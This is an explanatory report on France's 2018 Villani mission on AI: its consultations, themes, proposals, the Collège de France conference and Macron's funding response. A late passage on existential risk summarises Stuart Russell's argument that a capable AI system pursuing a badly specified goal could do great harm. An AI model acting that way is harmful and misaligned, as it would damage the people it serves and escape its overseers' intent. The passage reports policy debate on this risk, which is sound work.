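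The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, which replaced the CNNum, consulted the public again from 10 December 2025 to 12 January 2026 to help it choose its programme of work. Its *Digital Technology is a Collective Matter* (2026) reports 6,122 respondents and some "community bias", which presumably means that people already involved in the subject were more likely to answer. In a summary of responses, the Conseil recorded demands for European AI independent of the United States and China, and widespread concern about the environmental impact of digital technology. Villani's report had dealt with both subjects eight years earlier.

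The same bias probably affected the 2017 consultation, which relied on volunteers who had heard of it. This would do little harm to Villani's search for good ideas, since informed people often have them, but it was a bigger problem for his other aim, because people who visit a website about AI policy are already aware of the subject. He had another chance to reach the public on 5 April 2018, when OPECST took questions from viewers during its session on the finished report. The deputy Paula Forteza, who had herself given evidence to the mission, chose which questions to put to him. One viewer asked whether France could hope to lead in AI while helping American and Asian giants to set up there. Villani replied that the companies' interest showed France had talent worth competing for, and that protectionism would waste it.

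## From the interim findings to the handover in March 2018

On 7 December 2017, about halfway through the mission, Villani presented six themes to OPECST. The final report also has six parts, but the team merged two of the themes, moved another and gave inclusion, a minor subject in December, its own part.

| Theme in December 2017 | Place in the final report |
|---|---|
| Industrial policy | Part 1, with data |
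| Data | Part 1, with industrial policy |
| Work and training | Part 3 |
| Ecology | Part 4 |
| Ethics, trust and responsibility | Part 5 |
| Research | Part 2 |
| Inclusion (a topic within industrial policy) | Part 6 |

### Industrial policy and data

In December, industrial policy was the first theme and data was a separate one. The final report combined them in one part, on "an economic policy built around data", the longest of the six. Villani told OPECST in April 2018 that the two subjects were too entangled to separate. At the same session, the deputy Marie-Noëlle Battistel said the report dealt less fully with technology and software, which she considered essential. Villani replied that researchers around the world share their algorithms, so the fiercest competition lay elsewhere. He thought most of the value in AI came from using data and running experiments. He recalled a hearing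 on medical treatment at which a witness showed the team a study comparing algorithms and databases that found results depended far more on the quality of the database than on the algorithm.

The technology writer Olivier Ezratty thought this emphasis on data was a mistake. He complained on Opinions Libres that industrial policy, prominent in December, had shrunk to almost nothing by March, despite the report's 135 proposals. He argued that data are worth little without products that sell worldwide, and that the more openly a country shares its data, the less advantage the data give its own companies. In April, Villani gave a partial answer to this last objection, saying that the state could vary access so that European companies or public bodies saw more than others did.

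Villani and colleagues still proposed some industrial policy, so the complaint that it had faded is only half right. They proposed labels for French AI products, an information desk for companies that wanted to buy AI, changes to public purchasing, and support for European robotics and computer chips. They also wanted platforms on which companies, researchers and the state could pool data and computing power in each priority sector. They didn't say which French companies might lead which world markets, which was what Ezratty most wanted to know. The omission was partly deliberate. The team wrote that France and Europe would not necessarily find their place through a "European Google" and should invent their own model.

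The priority sectors in December were health, transport, the environment and defence. They were the same in March, except that the team had added security to defence. The report also has five annexes, on education, health, agriculture, transport, and defence and security. Ezratty assumed that these were the five sectors in which France hoped to lead, and found them closer to plans for catching up. Leading was never the aim for education, at least, which Villani had listed in December among the fields where France should experiment before committing itself.

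### Research and inclusion

Research moved from last place to second. In December Villani had told OPECST that scientists found more freedom at Google and Facebook than in public laboratories, but he had no remedy to offer yet. By March the team was proposing a network of institutes, called 3IA, within selected public universities and research bodies. These would be "free zones" for AI, with much less paperwork, substantial pay supplements and simple contracts for companies wanting to take part. The team also wanted to double starting salaries in public research, which it called the minimum needed to keep attracting young people.

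Ezratty doubted that more institutes would simplify French research, which already had Inria, the CNRS and several networks linking laboratories with companies. He wrote that the plan had begun with an institute in Paris and that regional interests had then influenced it, though he gave no source for this.

Inclusion gained the most prominence between the interim findings and the final report. In December it was an area for experiment within industrial policy, and Villani used the word to cover disability, dependency and keeping citizens informed. The final report devotes a whole part to it, beginning with the shortage of women in digital work. Villani and colleagues set a target of 40% women among students on digital courses by 2020, and proposed an automated system to help people deal with public administration. Despite Dominique Gillot's request in December, no heading in the report's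 table of contents mentions disability.

The team had less to add about employment. Villani said in December that nobody could honestly predict whether AI would bring mass unemployment or an economic revival, and in April he still called this the vaguest part of the report. The team's main proposal on employment was a permanent public "lab" that would forecast changes in jobs and test ways to help the workers most exposed to automation, so that the state could act before economists agreed.

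### The ethics committee

The proposal for an ethics committee shows how the mission settled a question, and how the government then reopened it.

In December Villani described several options to OPECST. The government could extend the remit of the Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE), which has advised on ethics in the life sciences and health since 1983. It could give the job to the CNIL, the data protection authority, or to the CNNum, whose staff made up most of his team. Or it could create an independent body, perhaps sharing a few members with the CCNE. Villani thought the CNIL and the CNNum would have conflicts of interest on some subjects. He said the team was undecided but would probably choose the independent body, as Gillot and Claude de Ganay had in their report for parliament. A separate committee would show that the subject mattered, and it could also consider economic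 and environmental questions that had little to do with bioethics.

In the final report, Villani and colleagues recommended a new national committee for digital technology and AI, modelled on the CCNE but separate from it. The president, ministers, the heads of both houses of parliament, universities and public bodies would be able to refer questions to it, and it could also take up subjects on its own initiative. The two committees could give joint opinions on subjects that concerned both, such as the use of AI with health data.

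The team wanted the new committee to be more open than its model. Citizens would also be able to refer questions to it, through a procedure the team left for later, and some of its members would be ordinary citizens. The team hoped for advice specific enough for engineers to use. As an example, the report cites a German commission on self-driving vehicles, whose recommendations of August 2017 could guide the people who program them.

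The matter was open again a week after the conference, when Villani told OPECST on 5 April that discussions would now begin on whether to create an independent committee or simply add a chamber to the CCNE. He no longer insisted on his report's answer and said only that some institution was necessary either way.

### The meaning of the title

In the introduction, Villani and colleagues wrote that giving AI a *sens*, the word used in the title, meant giving it "un cap, une signification et des explications" (a direction, a meaning and explanations).

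Direction covers the choice of priority sectors, data policy, support for research and efforts to limit AI's energy use. Villani told OPECST that public policy needed a direction because AI had developed largely outside its reach. Meaning refers to the purposes AI should serve. The team wanted machines to complement people's abilities without alienating them, and wanted AI to reduce inequality and not be a "black box" whose decisions nobody can follow. Explanation covers both the public's need to understand the technology and researchers' need to find out why their systems produce the results they do.

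The report does less for public understanding than for the other aims. In his foreword, Villani promised a version for a wider public with more about the history and mysteries of the field. In April, he said the team had drawn up a glossary and had a popular book in mind. Ezratty found the report very austere and regretted that it had no diagrams.

### Publication and handover

The mission formally ended on 8 March 2018. On 28 March the magazine *Le Point* published an article on ten of the report's proposals, and Ezratty linked to the article from Opinions Libres. The conference followed on 29 March. (Ezratty dates it to both the 28th and the 29th, but parliament's minutes support the 29th.) On 5 April Villani presented the report to a joint meeting of OPECST and the economic affairs committee of the Assemblée nationale.

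Prime Minister Édouard Philippe had commissioned the report, and the parliamentary minutes describe it as a report to him. The handover probably took place on the day of the conference. Villani told parliament that several companies had announced new French laboratories on the day he delivered the report, and Ezratty describes those announcements as part of the conference. But *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Cassard, 2019), an account for the newsletter of the Collège de France, the Paris research and teaching institution that hosted the event, does not name Philippe among the speakers. Macron closed the day with the government's response to the report.

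Cassard also says that 1,600 people took part in the online consultation, a figure missing from the report. That is a good deal fewer than the "thousands" of citizens Villani thanked in his foreword.

### The conference at the Collège de France

Villani and Mahjoubi opened the AI for Humanity conference. The morning sessions covered research and training, the effects of AI on society, and economic policy. Many were conversations between two people, often a minister and someone from outside the government. Frédérique Vidal, the research minister, discussed the appeal of public research with Yann LeCun, who worked for both Facebook and New York University. Mahjoubi spoke about data and citizens with Latanya Sweeney of Harvard.

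The programme also included Cathy O'Neil, the American mathematician known for her criticism of harmful algorithms, on bias and democracy. Stéphane Mallat of the Collège de France and Stuart Russell of Berkeley discussed the limits of neural networks, the technique behind most recent progress in AI. Mallat said that people needed to demystify the subject. He explained that a neural network has a very large number of parameters that nobody sets in advance. It adjusts them during training to reduce its errors, with the aim of giving good answers on data it has never seen. The difficulty is finding regularities among millions of variables.

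The organisers put Bruno Le Maire, the economy minister, on stage with Demis Hassabis, head of Google-owned DeepMind, for the session on how to produce AI champions. It was an odd choice for a country worried about foreign domination, but a topical one, since DeepMind, Fujitsu and Samsung were all setting up AI laboratories in France and IBM was expanding its research. Villani told parliament that colleagues in research had expressed strong fears about this. He said that if France didn't improve its public laboratories, the new ones would draw away their researchers. Ezratty thought the arrivals were good on balance because they could attract capital and help start-ups, but he expected them to push up the salaries local companies had to pay.

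In his speech, Villani summed up the report in three words: experimentation, sharing and sovereignty. The German research minister, Anja Karliczek, and the European commissioner for research, Carlos Moedas, then spoke about Europe's role.

### Macron's announcements

Macron promised more than €1.5 billion for AI over his five-year term, which ran to 2022. According to Cassard, nearly €400 million of this would come from the Fonds pour l'innovation et l'industrie, an existing state fund, and pay for calls for projects and competitions in breakthrough innovation. Macron also announced a national programme coordinated by Inria, with four or five research institutes based in university centres, and individual chairs to attract the best researchers. Higher education was to double its capacity for teaching AI.

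He also proposed a "GIEC" for AI, using the French initials of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). This independent body of experts from around the world would assess scientific developments and organise public debate about them. Villani's team had encouraged similar efforts by Quebec and UNESCO, but had concentrated on a French committee.

The sum came from the government, not the report. When Battistel asked Villani what his proposals would cost, he told OPECST that the team had done many calculations but had deliberately left the amounts out. He said spending on research, transport, training and defence differed so much in scale that totalling it would have been like adding "cabbages to carrots". This is a reasonable objection to a single total, but it doesn't explain why the team gave no figures for individual measures. Without them, parliament could not easily check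 whether the government had funded the strategy Villani recommended.

Villani was pleased with the amount. France IA had spread the same sum over about ten years, so the new government had in effect doubled the yearly funding, and he expected more money later for areas such as training. Ezratty calculated that it came to at least €300 million a year and suspected that most of it would come from the €10 billion innovation fund the government had already announced. Cassard's figure supports this for about a quarter of the total. Ezratty still thought it a respectable sum for a state, and warned against comparing it with the $15 billion announced by the Chinese company Alibaba, much of which was for acquisitions.

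### How far the government had prepared the ground

Macron almost certainly knew the report well in advance, since he announced all this on the day of the conference. Villani said the team had visited the ministries and been very well received in most of them. The team had also worked on amendments to the government's data protection bill, then before parliament, to make clear that a private company could work in the public interest, especially in health.

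The choice of Inria to lead the research network is the clearest sign of coordination. Villani told OPECST that the report had suggested this only "between the lines" and that the government had then said it openly. Inria employed Marc Schoenauer, the team's senior scientist, which may be one reason the team were so discreet.

Even so, the government did not accept everything. The team had asked for four to six institutes, and Macron's four or five were close to that. But it had also wanted to triple the number of people trained in AI within three years, and Macron promised only to double capacity. Ezratty reported that the plan to raise researchers' salaries was already meeting resistance, because the government feared similar demands from others.

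Ezratty took the timing as proof that the executive was in control, but thought that preparing the government's plan alongside the report would at least save time. Macron had been deputy general rapporteur of a commission led by the economist Jacques Attali, which produced proposals for economic growth in 2007 and 2008. President Nicolas Sarkozy had avoided those that might upset established groups such as taxi drivers, and Ezratty supposed that Macron had learned from this.

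### The danger "for now and for long"

At the launch in September 2017, Philippe had asked at what point an AI becomes "autonomous, living". Villani gave his answer to parliament on 5 April, saying that the danger "for now and for long" was not the singularity (the idea that machines will improve themselves beyond human control) or AI becoming autonomous. He said his whole team shared this conviction, as did all the experts in Europe who worked on these subjects, including leading figures such as LeCun.

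He was more worried about what people would do with the technology. Companies might use it in ways that increased inequality, and political campaigns might manipulate voters with targeted messages, as the consultancy Cambridge Analytica was then accused of doing. He also feared a future in which technology dictated people's actions, but he thought people would cause it themselves, through thoughtlessness or by using new weapons against one another.

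In the report, Villani and colleagues also set aside "speculative" ideas about existential threats and concentrated on everyday algorithms that already affected people's lives. In the section on autonomous weapons, they wrote that a machine able to handle any situation as a human can would require a technological breakthrough that had not happened and that many experts considered distant and not very credible. They still proposed an observatory to monitor the spread of autonomous weapons, because anyone with some training in AI could adapt civilian software to make one.

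Russell held a different view, which the mission could have heard from him, since he had given evidence and spoken at the conference a week earlier. He had argued in print that a very capable system, conscious or not, could do great harm by pursuing a goal that people had specified badly, and that researchers should work on the problem well before such systems existed. This argument is more serious than the one Villani dismissed in the same speech, about a conscious AI that sets out to destroy humanity for its own good. Russell worked in California, so he was not strictly an exception to a claim about experts in Europe. But by mentioning only LeCun, Villani gave members of parliament the impression that the leading researchers agreed, when two of those he had consulted did not.

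Ezratty noticed that the report also left out research on artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could match people at most kinds of task. He called this an elephant in the room, because the subject raised important ethical questions and DeepMind, which was about to open its Paris laboratory, was already working on it.

### The national coordinator

The team had also recommended a coordinator to carry out the strategy across ministries, because some were much better prepared for AI than others. A shared pool of about thirty specialists would advise the ministries. The government appointed Bertrand Pailhès as national coordinator, and he appeared before OPECST in 2019.
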